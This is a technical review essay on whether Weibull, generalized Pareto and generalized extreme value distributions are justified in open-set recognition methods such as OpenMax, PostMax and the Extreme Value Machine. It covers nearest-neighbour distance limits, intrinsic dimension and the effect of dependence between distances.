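The Weibull fits less well when the tail is far from exponential. If the features of a class are spread evenly over a ball, no distance from the centre can exceed the ball's radius, and the exceedances of a high threshold are almost uniform. The best-fitting Weibull puts 7% of them beyond that limit, and the largest error in its cumulative probability is 0.08. For a power-law tail in which the chance of a larger exceedance is 1/(1 + y)², the fitted Weibull has κ = 0.71 and its tail falls much too fast. It gives a chance of about one in a million of passing a level that one in a thousand exceedances should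 pass.

For OpenMax these errors are mostly harmless. A weight hardly changes when W moves from 0.99 to 0.997, and even the error of 0.08 is small next to the error a badly placed origin can cause. The errors become serious if someone reads 1 − W as the probability of a rare event. Scheirer and colleagues report that their method often works well when it treats a top score as an outlier only if the fitted distribution function exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁸ there, a level at which the fitted probability depends far more on the assumed family than on the data.

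### Distances that are Weibull throughout

Another argument for the Weibull does not rely on maxima. In *The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances* (2007), Burghouts, Smeulders and Geusebroek argue that distances between feature vectors follow a Weibull distribution as a whole. A Euclidean distance is the square root of a sum with one term per feature. If the terms were many and independent, the sum would be close to normal, but image features are correlated, and they argue that this leads to a Weibull instead.

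The Gaussian example fits this exactly, since exp(−r²/2) is the upper tail of a Weibull with κ = 2, λ = √2 and its origin at zero. But correlation alone does not guarantee a Weibull distribution. If all features of a class are multiples of one Gaussian variable, they are perfectly correlated, but the distance from the mean is the absolute value of a Gaussian, which is not Weibull. The argument therefore depends on particular kinds of dependence, and whether a given network's features have them has to be measured.

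If the argument does hold for a network, it supports a different fit from the one OpenMax uses. The code comments in *weibull.R*, a set of R functions from 2007, distinguish two ways to model values above a threshold with a Weibull. The "shift" method assumes that the exceedances themselves are Weibull, with the origin at the threshold. The "tail" method keeps the origin at zero and assumes that the values above the threshold u are distributed like the upper part of an ordinary Weibull, so that

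P(distance > u + y, given distance > u) = exp(−[(u + y)^κ − u^κ]/λ^κ).

According to the code's comments, the shift method is far easier to compute but less suitable for the code's purposes. In the Gaussian example, the tail method is exact. It also stays consistent when the tail size changes, because the same κ and λ apply above every threshold.

This defence also conflicts with the argument from bounded scores, so a paper cannot use both for the same distances. A Weibull variable has no upper bound, and its maxima have a Gumbel limit for every κ. If distances are Weibull throughout, their maxima therefore do not have a reversed Weibull limit, and the excesses over a high threshold approach an exponential distribution.

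### The comparison on face scores

The best empirical case for the Weibull comes from an experiment by Scheirer and colleagues on BSSR1, a collection of biometric scores from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used two face recognition algorithms with 517 probes each. The first ranked the right person first for 462 probes, and the second for 436. For each probe, they fitted the ordinary Weibull, the reversed Weibull and the generalized extreme value distribution to a tail of 75 non-match scores. They then predicted from each fit whether the recognition had succeeded, and plotted the rate of wrongly predicted successes against the rate of wrongly predicted failures.

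For both algorithms, the Weibull clearly outperformed the generalized extreme value distribution, and the reversed Weibull came close to the ordinary one. Scheirer and colleagues take this to confirm that the Weibull is the right family for bounded scores.

The experiment, however, measured how well each fit predicts success, not how closely it follows the scores. The generalized extreme value family includes the reversed Weibull as the case ξ < 0, so with the same fitting method it can match the data at least as well. Its predictions are probably worse because it is more flexible. A small error in the estimated ξ greatly changes the extrapolated tail, and the prediction depends on that tail. This is a practical argument for a restricted family, and a good one when the tail is small.

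The theorem allows only the reversed Weibull for maxima, so if the method's success comes from the theorem, it is harder to explain why the two Weibulls performed alike. Scheirer and colleagues also show six Weibull curves fitted to fingerprint scores, five from successful recognitions and one from a failure, and find that neither shape nor position distinguishes the failure from the successes. Whether the top score is an outlier does distinguish them, so the exact curve may matter little.

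The experiment is also limited evidence about deep networks because its data are non-match scores rather than distances within a class. There were only 55 failed recognitions for one algorithm and 81 for the other, so a single failure changes an error rate by more than one percentage point.

### PostMax and the generalized Pareto

In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues replace the Weibull with the generalized Pareto distribution. The group includes Boult, one of the two developers of OpenMax. They write that earlier methods based on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem had limited success in practice because their parameters were hard to choose. They consider it an advantage that their method, PostMax, needs no tail size.

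PostMax scores an input by dividing its largest activation by the magnitude of its feature vector, rather than by using distances. Cruz and colleagues found that in large networks trained on ImageNet, unknown inputs tend to have feature vectors of larger magnitude than known ones, so the division lowers their scores. Earlier work had observed the reverse on small datasets. PostMax fits one generalized Pareto distribution to the scores of all correctly classified training images. At test time, it uses the value of the fitted distribution function at an input's score as the probability that the input belongs to the predicted class.

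The generalized Pareto distribution matches the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, but the data do not, because the theorem concerns exceedances of a high threshold. Cruz and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the smallest score of a correctly classified training image. Every other such score exceeds it, so the fit covers the whole distribution. A generalized Pareto density falls throughout its range, rises throughout it or, at ξ = −1, is flat, so it cannot fit scores that peak in the middle. Unknown inputs also have low scores, whereas the theorem describes the upper tail.

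PostMax nevertheless performed well. Cruz and colleagues compared it with four methods that involve no extreme value fit, on two large networks and seven sets of unknown images, and it came first on every set. One of their two main measures, operational open-set accuracy, is the share of test images that a method either classifies correctly or correctly rejects as unknown, at a threshold chosen beforehand on other images. The other, AUROC, is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The figures below compare PostMax with the maximum softmax probability on the network Hiera-H.

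| Unknown images | Accuracy, PostMax | Accuracy, softmax | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| iNaturalist | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-21K-P Easy | 0.818 | 0.740 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The exception came when they chose the threshold with the "Easy" unknowns and tested on a harder set, whose classes resemble the known ones. PostMax still ranked the images better than softmax, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73, but its threshold transferred less well, and its accuracy was 0.634 against 0.673.

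PostMax's gains are not evidence for the generalized Pareto over the Weibull. A distribution function that rises with the score keeps the inputs in the same order, so AUROC cannot depend on which one is used. Accuracy doesn't depend on it either, because the procedure picks its threshold from the observed scores, so any strictly increasing function would lead to the same decisions. The gains must come from dividing by the length of the feature vector. Cruz and colleagues left OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine out of the comparison, saying they performed much worse, but those methods differ from PostMax in far more than the distribution they fit.

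### Testing the fit directly

Bendale and Boult judged their Weibull fits by how well OpenMax recognised images. Larger tail sizes made it reject more unknown and fooling images, but also more known ones, and beyond a tail size of 20 the F-measure, which combines both kinds of error, began to fall. Choosing the tail size this way is sensible for tuning a classifier, but it does not test the distribution, because a curve that fits badly can still reject the right number of images. They also tried Euclidean distance, cosine distance and a combination of the two, and performance differed only slightly. Since cosine distance cannot exceed 2 and Euclidean distance has no fixed limit, OpenMax's performance seems not to depend much on the exact form of the tail.

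A direct test would compare the fitted curve with the distances. Chanseok Park maintains a package, listed on R-universe, that tests whether data follow a Weibull distribution and estimates the origin from a Weibull plot, a graph on which Weibull data fall on a straight line. For a single class, such a test has little power. With 20 values, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a fixed curve rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the empirical and fitted cumulative distributions is at least about 0.29. Even uniform exceedances differ from the best-fitting Weibull by at most 0.08, and the test would need close to 300 values to have a reasonable chance of detecting that difference.

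Pooling the classes solves this. One could fit each class's curve on half of its images, apply it to the exceedances in the other half, and combine the results for all 1,000 classes. If the Weibull is right, the combined values of W should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from the error from fitting each curve to few distances. A simulation with true Weibull data can measure that error. The test could use the distances that Bendale and Boult released with their code, which cover the correctly classified training images of every ImageNet class, 1,224 of them in their example class. The same data could show whether the shifted Weibull, the Weibull with its origin at zero or the generalized Pareto comes closest for that network.

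## When do the smallest distances follow a Weibull distribution?

The argument for the Weibull is much stronger for the smallest distances, because the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is an actual minimum and cannot be below zero. In the best case, a short calculation proves the Weibull limit and gives its shape parameter.

### The distance to the nearest point

Fix a point x₀ in a feature space with p dimensions, and draw n independent points from a density f that is continuous and positive at x₀. A ball of radius r around x₀ has volume V·r^p, where V is the volume of the unit ball (π in the plane). If r is small, the density hardly changes inside the ball, so a single draw lands there with a probability close to f(x₀)·V·r^p. The nearest point is farther away than r only if all n draws miss the ball, so

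P(nearest distance > r) ≈ (1 − f(x₀)·V·r^p)ⁿ.

Now let the radius shrink as the sample grows, with r = t·n^(−1/p). The right-hand side becomes (1 − f(x₀)·V·t^p/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−f(x₀)·V·t^p). In the original units,

P(nearest distance > r) ≈ exp(−n·f(x₀)·V·r^p).

This is an ordinary Weibull distribution with its origin at zero, shape κ = p and scale λ = (n·f(x₀)·V)^(−1/p). The density f(x₀) affects only the scale.

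With 1,000 points spread evenly over a unit square, the formula gives a median nearest distance of 0.015 from the centre, which agrees with the exact calculation. With 1,000 points in a 20-dimensional unit cube, it gives 0.83. That cannot be right, because a ball of that radius extends beyond the cube's faces, which are only 0.5 from the centre. The scale λ falls to 0.5 only at about 41 million points. The limit holds in every dimension, but the number of points needed for it to be a good approximation grows exponentially with p.

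### Dimension as a shape parameter

A positive density in all p dimensions is sufficient for a Weibull limit but not necessary. Let F(r) be the probability that a draw lands within r of x₀. If the smallest possible distance is zero, the nearest distance has a Weibull limit when F behaves like a power of r near zero. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) states this condition using two radii, r and w. As both shrink, F(r)/F(w) approaches (r/w)^m for some exponent m, which is the Weibull's shape parameter.

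The exponent is called the local intrinsic dimension. Houle defines it as the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r goes to zero, and *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) adopts this definition. If F(r) = c·r^m, the ratio equals m at every radius. For points spread smoothly over a surface, m is the dimension of the surface, however many coordinates the space has. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) therefore replaces p with a smaller intrinsic dimension for such data.

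Despite its name, m describes distances and not necessarily geometry. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) illustrates this with three sets of points in the plane that have m = 1, 2 and 4. The points are dense near the centre when m = 1 and sparse there when m = 4. The exponent m need not be a whole number.

The exponent also depends on where x₀ lies and on how one measures distance. The table gives the limit in some simple cases, with the shape measured from the smallest possible distance.

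| Situation | Smallest possible distance | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ inside a class that fills p dimensions | 0 | p |
| x₀ on a smooth m-dimensional surface that holds the class | 0 | m |
| x₀ at height h above a flat m-dimensional surface | h | m/2 |
| x₀ outside a class with a flat edge, at distance h | h | (p + 1)/2 |
| Cosine distance, directions filling m dimensions | 0 | m/2 |

In the third row, a point at distance s along the surface is at distance √(h² + s²) from x₀, so a small increase in distance beyond h corresponds to a much larger s. In the fourth row, a ball that reaches slightly past the edge cuts off a cap whose volume grows as the (p + 1)/2 power of its depth. Cosine distance halves the shape parameter because 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2 at small angles.

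Researchers estimate m from several neighbours at once. Let w be the distance from x₀ to its (k+1)-th neighbour. If the power law holds, the k nearer distances behave like independent draws with distribution function (r/w)^m, so the average of log(w/r) over them is close to 1/m. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) credits Amsaleg and colleagues (2015) with estimating local intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours. The distances below a small threshold follow a power law, which is a reflected generalized Pareto with ξ = −1/m, as *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) correctly states. *Unsupervised Feature Selection* describes these distances as Weibull, but the Weibull is the limit only for the smallest distance.

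### The Extreme Value Machine

*The Extreme Value Machine*, by Rudd, Jain, Scheirer and Boult, uses small distances to draw a boundary around each known class. For a training point xᵢ, the method finds the τ nearest training points of other classes and halves their distances. Each half-distance is a "margin", the distance from xᵢ to the point midway between it and its rival. The method fits a Weibull with its origin at zero to these margins by maximum likelihood, and defines the inclusion function

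Ψ(xᵢ, x′) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x′‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

Ψ is the upper tail of the fitted Weibull, evaluated at the full distance from xᵢ to the new input x′. It is near 1 when x′ is close to xᵢ and falls towards 0 around the midpoint between xᵢ and the other classes. A known class's score is the largest Ψ over its training points (or an average of the few largest), and the method rejects an input if every class scores below a threshold. To save memory, it drops training points that other points of the same class cover with a Ψ of at least 0.5. On the first 50 ImageNet classes, this left 16,309 of 64,817 points.

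The Margin Distribution Theorem is the justification for Ψ. It assumes that there are enough points of other classes and that the margins have a continuous, non-degenerate limit distribution. The proof applies the Fisher–Tippett theorem to the negated margins. Since these are below zero, it concludes that their limit is a reversed Weibull distribution, so the margins themselves have an ordinary Weibull limit.

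If the other classes have positive density at xᵢ, the conclusion is correct, and Ψ fitted to a set of minima would be the probability that a fresh sample of the other classes has no points within 2‖xᵢ − x′‖ of xᵢ. But the fit uses the τ smallest margins instead, which changes the curve considerably. For margins that follow the power law exactly, the maximum-likelihood Weibull has shape 1.62m instead of m. With τ = 20 in the plane, its scale is also 3.3 times that of the nearest margin's distribution.

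The tail can also be large. Rudd and colleagues chose τ by treating some of the known classes as unknown and keeping the value that worked best. This gave 75 neighbours, or 0.5% of the training set, for a dataset of letters with 16 features. For ImageNet, with 4,096 features from AlexNet, it gave 33,998, about half the training set. They found this surprising, and suggest that boundary points can lie in more directions when a space has more dimensions. They report that both tail sizes come to 0.17 when divided by the number of dimensions and the number of classes. For the letters, however, this requires counting roughly all 26 classes, and the figure is 0.31 with the 15 classes known in each run. The scaling also does not justify applying the theorem, since a ball that contains half of all points is too large to guarantee a power law within it.

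For ImageNet, cosine similarity replaced Euclidean distance, which worked poorly. If the margin is half the cosine distance, the boundary is no longer midway between two points, because half of a small cosine distance corresponds to about 71% of the angle between them.

Even so, on ImageNet the Extreme Value Machine clearly outperformed a method that thresholds the distance to the nearest class mean, and on the letter data it performed about as well as the best existing classifier while storing far fewer points.

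### A bound of zero and an endpoint above zero

The proof incorrectly infers a Weibull limit from the fact that distances are bounded below by zero, and the same inference fails for bounded scores. If points from other classes become rare so quickly near xᵢ that F(r) behaves like exp(−1/r) for small r, the minima have a Gumbel limit even though distances can be arbitrarily close to zero.

A more common problem is that zero may be a lower bound without being the endpoint of the distribution. In *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, Vignotto and Engelke (2020) object that fixing the endpoint at zero rules out perfectly separated classes. If every point of the other classes is at least h away from xᵢ, the smallest possible margin is h/2. The theorem then allows a Weibull that starts at h/2, but Ψ has no parameter for the starting point.

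To see the effect, suppose xᵢ is at 0 on a line and the distances to the τ nearest points of another class are spread evenly between h and h + 1. The true shape is 1 for every gap h, because the points fill one dimension evenly from the edge of the class onwards. The table shows the result of fitting a Weibull with its origin at zero to the half-distances by maximum likelihood, using a tail large enough that sampling error is negligible.

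| Gap h | Fitted κ | Distance at which Ψ falls to 0.99 | Distance at which Ψ falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 41 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Changing only the gap raises the fitted shape from 1.6 to 41. Rudd and colleagues report that the shape κ is generally larger than 2 in practice, which could reflect the dimension of the features, gaps between classes, or both.

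The fit approximates the margins reasonably well. At h/2, where the correct curve is still exactly 1, Ψ is 0.94 for a gap of 1 and 0.92 for a gap of 10. But Ψ is too permissive around an isolated class. With a gap of 10, it accepts any input within 4.7 of xᵢ with a score of at least 0.99, even if the members of the class are all within 0.1 of each other. Correcting the endpoint would not help, because Ψ would then be exactly 1 up to a distance of 5.

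Vignotto and Engelke consider this the method's most important drawback. A class far from the other known classes gets wide margins, so an unknown class that appears nearby is accepted as part of it. The distance between two known classes doesn't indicate where an unknown class will be. For the same reason, they warn against tuning such a method by treating some known classes as unknown.

### Distances from the new input

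The two alternatives that Vignotto and Engelke propose ignore the distances between known classes and treat all training points as one large class.

Vignotto and Engelke's GPD classifier uses the distances between the new input x₀ and the training points. If x₀ lies inside the region where the training density is positive and continuous, the nearest-distance calculation applies, and the negated distances have a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = −1/p. The classifier estimates ξ as minus the average of log(w/r) over the k nearest training points. Vignotto and Engelke prove that, for such an input, this estimate converges to −1/p as n and k grow and k/n shrinks to zero. If x₀ is a positive distance away from the training distribution, the nearest distances all approach the same positive value, so their ratios approach 1 and the estimate converges to zero.

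The classifier therefore multiplies the estimate by p and rejects x₀ if the product is too close to 0 instead of −1. If x₀ passes, the classifier also checks that the training density around it is high enough. It does this by estimating the radius of a ball around x₀ that contains a share 1/n of the training distribution. This radius is w·k^ξ, with the estimated ξ, and the classifier rejects x₀ if it is too large. The classifier sets both thresholds using the training points.

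The simpler GEV classifier computes the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour, fits a generalized extreme value distribution with negative shape to the negated distances, and rejects a new input if its nearest distance is improbably large under the fit. These distances are real minima, unlike the values that OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine fit, but they come from regions with different densities. Vignotto and Engelke acknowledge that the fit is therefore heuristic, because the theorem covers the minimum distance from a fixed point, not from a random one.

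The mixture matters most for large nearest distances, which are the ones the classifier has to judge. For a class with two independent Gaussian features of variance 1, averaging the Weibull formula over the class gives

P(nearest distance > r) ≈ (1 − e^(−z))/z, with z = n·r²/2.

For small r, this agrees with a Weibull of shape 2. For larger r, it falls only as 1/r², because points in the sparse outer region have distant neighbours. The 95th percentile is 3.5 times the median, compared with 2.1 times for a Weibull of shape 2. A Weibull that starts at zero would need a shape of about 1.2 to match both the median and the 95th percentile.

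Vignotto and Engelke compared the methods on a toy example with two features, 600 training points from three Gaussian classes and 800 test points, some from a fourth class. The fourth class is well separated from the others but closer to one of them than the known classes are to each other. The AUROC was 0.853 for the Extreme Value Machine, 0.997 for the GPD classifier and 0.999 for the GEV classifier. The estimates of ξ were close to −1/2 for known inputs, as the theory predicts, and much closer to 0 for unknown inputs.

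This is good evidence of the problem with isolated classes, but it does not separate out the effect of a wrong endpoint. Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, so the true endpoint is zero for every pair of classes, as the Extreme Value Machine assumes. For the same reason, the estimates for unknown inputs would converge to −1/2 with enough data. Vignotto and Engelke note that the classes overlap in principle and are only effectively separated at this sample size. The GEV classifier's result also provides little evidence about its fit, because its score ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the nearest distance.

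On the letters dataset, the GPD classifier had the best F-measure, and all three extreme value methods beat two standard anomaly detectors, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. The Extreme Value Machine could not be used on a medical dataset with 21 features, because that dataset has only one known class, healthy patients. On the medical dataset, the AUROC for detecting thyroid disease was 0.931 for the GPD classifier, 0.897 for the GEV classifier, 0.912 for the support vector machine and 0.760 for the isolation forest. The GPD classifier's AUROC is for the best of five values of k, chosen by the resulting ROC curve, but performance varied little with k. Vignotto and Engelke left tests on features from deep networks to future work.

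### Thousands of dimensions

In 4,096 dimensions, the prediction ξ = −1/p means that the distances to the 20 nearest neighbours are almost equal. On average, the nearest neighbour would be only 0.09% closer than the 21st. Multiplying the estimate of ξ by p avoids tiny numbers, but the prediction still requires the density to be nearly constant over the ball that contains these neighbours. A class spread evenly over a 4,096-dimensional ball needs about 10¹²³³ points before the centre's nearest neighbour typically lies within half the radius.

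As an example with a realistic sample, suppose a Gaussian class has 4,096 independent features with variance 1 and 1,000 training points, and k = 20. For a typical new member of the class, the distances to the training points are roughly normal with mean 90.5 and standard deviation 0.87. The estimate of ξ is about −1/280, and multiplying it by p gives −15 instead of −1. For an input from an unknown class with the same mean and twice the variance, the result is −13. The difference is in the expected direction, but each estimate has a random error of about 3, so the test can hardly distinguish the two inputs.

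The distances themselves easily separate the known input from the unknown one. The 21st neighbour is about 89 away from the known input and 109 away from the unknown one, and this distance varies by less than 1 among typical members of the class. The GPD classifier would therefore still reject the unknown input at its second step. The factor k^ξ in the radius is about 0.99 here, so the shape parameter has almost no effect and the step amounts to a threshold on the distance to the 21st neighbour.

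Features of real networks are not independent and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If they lie on a surface of dimension 20, the limit for ξ is −1/20, and multiplying by p = 4,096 gives −205. The test would have to use the surface's dimension instead of p, or thresholds taken from the data, as Vignotto and Engelke recommend. The exponent also depends on scale. If the features lie on a surface apart from slight noise in all directions, the exponent is the surface's dimension at radii well above the noise, and p below it.

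Estimating the dimension is difficult too. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that nearest-neighbour estimators fall far below the true value when the dimension is high, as in the Gaussian example. One of these estimators is the same as −1/ξ in the GPD classifier apart from how it counts neighbours. They also prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as in most architectures. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of ResNet-34, even within single ImageNet classes, so the bias varies between layers. The estimates closely follow a measure of how widely the variance is spread over directions.

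*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes an estimator that converges to the true dimension for any data distribution. But the estimate used by the GPD classifier also converges when its assumptions hold, and the problem is how many samples it needs to do so.

For language models, the smallest distances may not have a Weibull limit. Schulte and Rügamer point out that there are only countably many possible prompts, so the features of a deterministic model have dimension zero. If a given prompt has positive probability, a large enough sample contains it again, and the nearest distance is exactly zero. A Weibull distribution may still describe the distances in samples too small to contain repeats, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

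The most direct evidence on real data comes from *PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting generated samples that are suspiciously close to training data. *PRIVET* derives a Weibull distribution for nearest-neighbour distances in low dimensions and a Gumbel distribution in high dimensions. The two are hard to tell apart in high dimensions because, when κ is large and r is near λ, (r/λ)^κ is close to exp(κ(r − λ)/λ), which is the Gumbel form. The paper fits both distributions to six datasets of images, tables and human genomes, and keeps the better fit for each. Within the range used for fitting, the curves also match nearest-neighbour distances from held-out points. At smaller distances, some datasets deviate from the curves, most clearly the CelebA face images and the genomes.

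These results support an extreme value fit for unusually small nearest distances. Szatkownik and colleagues chose each fitting range by looking at the data, and the upper ends fell between the 1st and 20th percentiles of distances. An open set detector has to identify unusually large nearest distances, which lie outside all of these ranges.

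## Does it matter that the distances are not independent?

Both limit theorems assume independent draws, but the distances in these fits depend on each other in several ways. OpenMax measures every distance from a class mean that it computed from the same images. Datasets contain near-duplicate photographs, and some pipelines feed several crops of each image through the network. The images of a class also form clusters, such as breeds of dog or pictures from one photo session. Methods that compare pairs of training points use each point many times. (The trained weights depend on the images too, but that is a separate problem.)

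Extreme value theory requires some restriction on dependence. If all draws are copies of a single one, the maximum is that draw and can have any distribution (Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzen, 1983, *Extremes and Related Properties of Random Sequences and Processes*).

### The exchangeability defence

Scheirer and colleagues argue that independence can be relaxed to exchangeability, meaning that reordering the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They cite Berman's *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Term in Sequences of Dependent Random Variables* (1962) to conclude that the limiting distribution is then at most a mixture of extreme value distributions, and that under a mild extra condition it is the same as for independent draws. They consider exchangeability a weak assumption because the form of a score distribution should not depend on which classes the system compares.

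Exchangeability is a weak condition, because shuffling any finite list of distances makes it exchangeable. Identical copies of a single distance are also exchangeable, so exchangeability alone cannot restrict the limit. Scheirer and colleagues give an example of exchangeability in which later samples do not depend on earlier ones, but for identically distributed variables that would be independence.

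Berman's theorem has further conditions. Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, summarise it as follows. By de Finetti's theorem, the terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent draws from one distribution once the value of some shared random factor is given. Suppose that, for large values, this factor multiplies the tail probability of a reference distribution by a random amount A, and that the reference distribution lies in the domain of attraction of H. Then

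P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → E[H(x)^A],

where E is the average over A. For each fixed value of A, H^A is an extreme value distribution with the same shape ξ as H but a different location or scale. If H is Gumbel and A is 1 or 4 with equal probability, for example, the limit is an equal mixture of two Gumbel distributions that lie log 4 = 1.39 apart.

The limit is an extreme value distribution if A is constant, but rarely otherwise. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is one for every H only if A is constant or follows a positive stable distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

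A mixture of Weibulls need not be a Weibull either. Mixing exponentials (Weibulls with κ = 1) with scales 1 and 2 in equal parts gives

P(Y > y) = ½e^(−y) + ½e^(−y/2).

The hazard rate of this mixture starts at 0.75 and falls towards 0.5 as the component with the larger scale comes to dominate. A Weibull hazard rate is either constant or runs between zero and infinity, so no Weibull matches the mixture. No generalized Pareto matches it either, because a decreasing generalized Pareto hazard rate always falls towards zero. The practical error is small here, though. Under the maximum-likelihood Weibull, which has κ = 0.94, the probability of exceeding y = 8 is 0.7%, compared with 0.9% under the mixture.

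Chernick (1980), in *A limit theorem for the maximum term in a particular EARMA(1,1) sequence*, gives an exchangeable sequence whose limit is not of extreme value type. Each term is βεᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent exponential variables with mean 1 and β is between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − β, the term also includes a variable S, which is exponential with mean 1 and the same for the whole sequence. Every term is then exponential with mean 1, and for x above S,

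P(X > x, given S) = e^(−x/β) · (β + (1 − β)e^(S/β)).

The factor in brackets corresponds to A. It varies with S but is never below 1, which rules out the positive stable case. The maximum also grows like β log n, compared with log n for independent exponentials. In the general version of this process, a parameter ρ controls how long the common part persists. Chernick had shown earlier that the limit is the same as for independent exponentials whenever ρ is below 1. It differs only at ρ = 1, when the common part never fades.

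Without Berman's conditions, even "at most a mixture" is too strong a claim. Herrmann and colleagues repeat Berman's example of normal variables that all have the same correlation ρ > 0 with each other. Each variable can be written as the sum of a normal part that they all share and an independent normal part. The maximum of the independent parts varies less and less as n grows, so the overall maximum, after subtraction of a suitable constant, converges to the distribution of the shared part, which is normal with variance ρ. Convergence can require a very large sample. With ρ = 0.01, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the maximum of 1,000 independent normals has one of about 0.35.

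### One network has one value of the shared factor

Conditioning on the shared factor is a better defence of using extreme value theory than the mixture theorem. The mixture describes maxima over many repetitions, each with its own value of the factor, but a user has one network and one set of images per class, so the factor takes a single value. Given that value, the distances are independent draws from one distribution, and the ordinary theorems apply. This conditional distribution is the right one for judging new inputs, provided that they share the factor.

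In Chernick's sequence with β = 0.5, the excesses over any threshold above S are exponential with mean 0.5, whatever S is. Over many repetitions of the sequence, the excesses over a fixed threshold have mean 1. A fit to one long sequence would give 0.5, which is correct for further terms of that sequence.

The exchangeability defence suits meta-recognition well, which fits a separate curve to each probe's scores. A blurred probe may lower all its scores together, but the fit only has to describe that probe's scores. However, exchangeability does little to justify the fit, because the conditional distribution still has to lie in the right domain of attraction and the tail still has to be small enough.

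The argument fails when a fit combines data with different values of the factor. This may happen in EAGLE, which uses one maximum per image. If lighting or focus shifts all patch distances in an image together, each maximum has its own value of the factor, and the fitted maxima follow a mixture over those values. The argument also fails when new inputs have a different value from the training data, for instance because all training images of a class came from one camera and the new ones come from another.

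### The class mean and clusters

The class mean is also a shared factor, but it changes whenever an example is added. The distances for different n therefore do not form one infinite exchangeable sequence, so Berman's theorem does not apply to them directly.

Using the estimated mean instead of the true one changes each distance by at most the gap between the two means, which shrinks like 1/√n. For Gaussian features in a fixed number of dimensions, this change soon becomes negligible because the spread of the maximum distance shrinks only like 1/√(log n). The change still matters for a class with a sharp edge. Suppose a class has one feature, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and let m be the average of n examples. The example farthest from m is close to whichever end is farther from m, so the largest distance is about 1 + |m|. The gap between that example and the end is only of order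 1/n, much smaller than the variation in m. The largest distance minus 1, multiplied by √n, therefore converges in distribution to the absolute value of a normal variable, not a reversed Weibull.

Dependence is no longer a problem once the centre m is fixed. Distances from m then have an endpoint at 1 + |m| and a flat density just below it, so they lie in the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1, as they would if the true mean were known.

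Each training example also pulls the mean towards itself, which introduces a small bias. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the squared distance of a training example from the mean is on average (n − 1)/(n + 1) times that of a new class member. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, about 2.2% of new members lie beyond the distance that 2% of training examples exceed. With 4,096 features and 100 examples, about 13% do. For Euclidean distance, multiplying each training distance by n/(n − 1) corrects the bias by giving exactly the distance from the mean of the other examples.

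Distances from clustered images are still independent if each image falls into a cluster independently of the others, but they come from a mixture distribution. Suppose half of a class has exponential distances with scale 1 and half with scale 2. The wide cluster then accounts for 96% of the largest 2% of distances, and the hazard rate above the cutoff for that 2% falls only from 0.52 to 0.5. The tail is therefore nearly exponential, but it contains almost no information about the narrow cluster.

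The case is different when a single coin toss sets the scale for every distance in the class. The largest distance is then near either log n or 2 log n, depending on the toss. The gap between these values grows with n, so no rescaling common to both outcomes gives a mixture of ordinary extreme value distributions. Scheirer and colleagues allow the parameters to differ between pairs of classes but do not distinguish these two cases.

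Whether dependence between images from the same photo session matters depends on the number and size of the sessions. If a class consists of a few large sessions, each with its own lighting, the tail may come mostly from one of them and describe images from new sessions poorly. If the class consists of many small sessions, the dependence is local.

### Near-duplicates and the extremal index

Leadbetter and colleagues developed the theory of local dependence for stationary sequences, whose joint distributions do not change along the sequence. Their condition D requires the maxima of widely separated stretches to be nearly independent. Under D, if the rescaled maximum has a non-degenerate limit, that limit is an extreme value distribution. A second condition, D′, rules out clusters of large values. If both hold, the limit is the same as for independent draws from the same distribution.

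Images have no natural order, and the maximum does not depend on order, so we can place near-duplicates next to each other. Dependence among them then extends only as far as the group. But dependence caused by a factor shared by the whole class does not fade with separation, so condition D generally fails. Herrmann and colleagues prove that for one large family of exchangeable sequences, D holds only if the draws are independent.

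When D holds but large values cluster, the strength of the clustering is usually measured by the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. For large n and x,

P(Mₙ ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn),

so n dependent draws have about the same maximum as θn independent ones. If every image appears in four identical copies, 1,000 distances contain only 250 different values and θ is 0.25. Herrmann and colleagues describe a less trivial case, the moving maximum, in which each term is the largest of the current and the k previous values of an independent sequence, up to a constant. Its extremal index is 1/(k + 1), so k = 3 also gives 0.25.

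As long as θ is above zero, H^θ has the same shape ξ as H and differs only in location or scale, but the tail contains less information. With θ = 0.25, large values arrive in groups of about four, so a tail of 20 distances contains about as much information as 5 independent ones. The threshold is still at the top 2% of distances and the fitted curve still estimates the same tail, but its standard errors roughly double. For roughly exponential tails, *Estimating Tail Decay for Stationary Sequences via Extreme Values* proves that estimates of the rate of decay stay consistent under modest restrictions on dependence.

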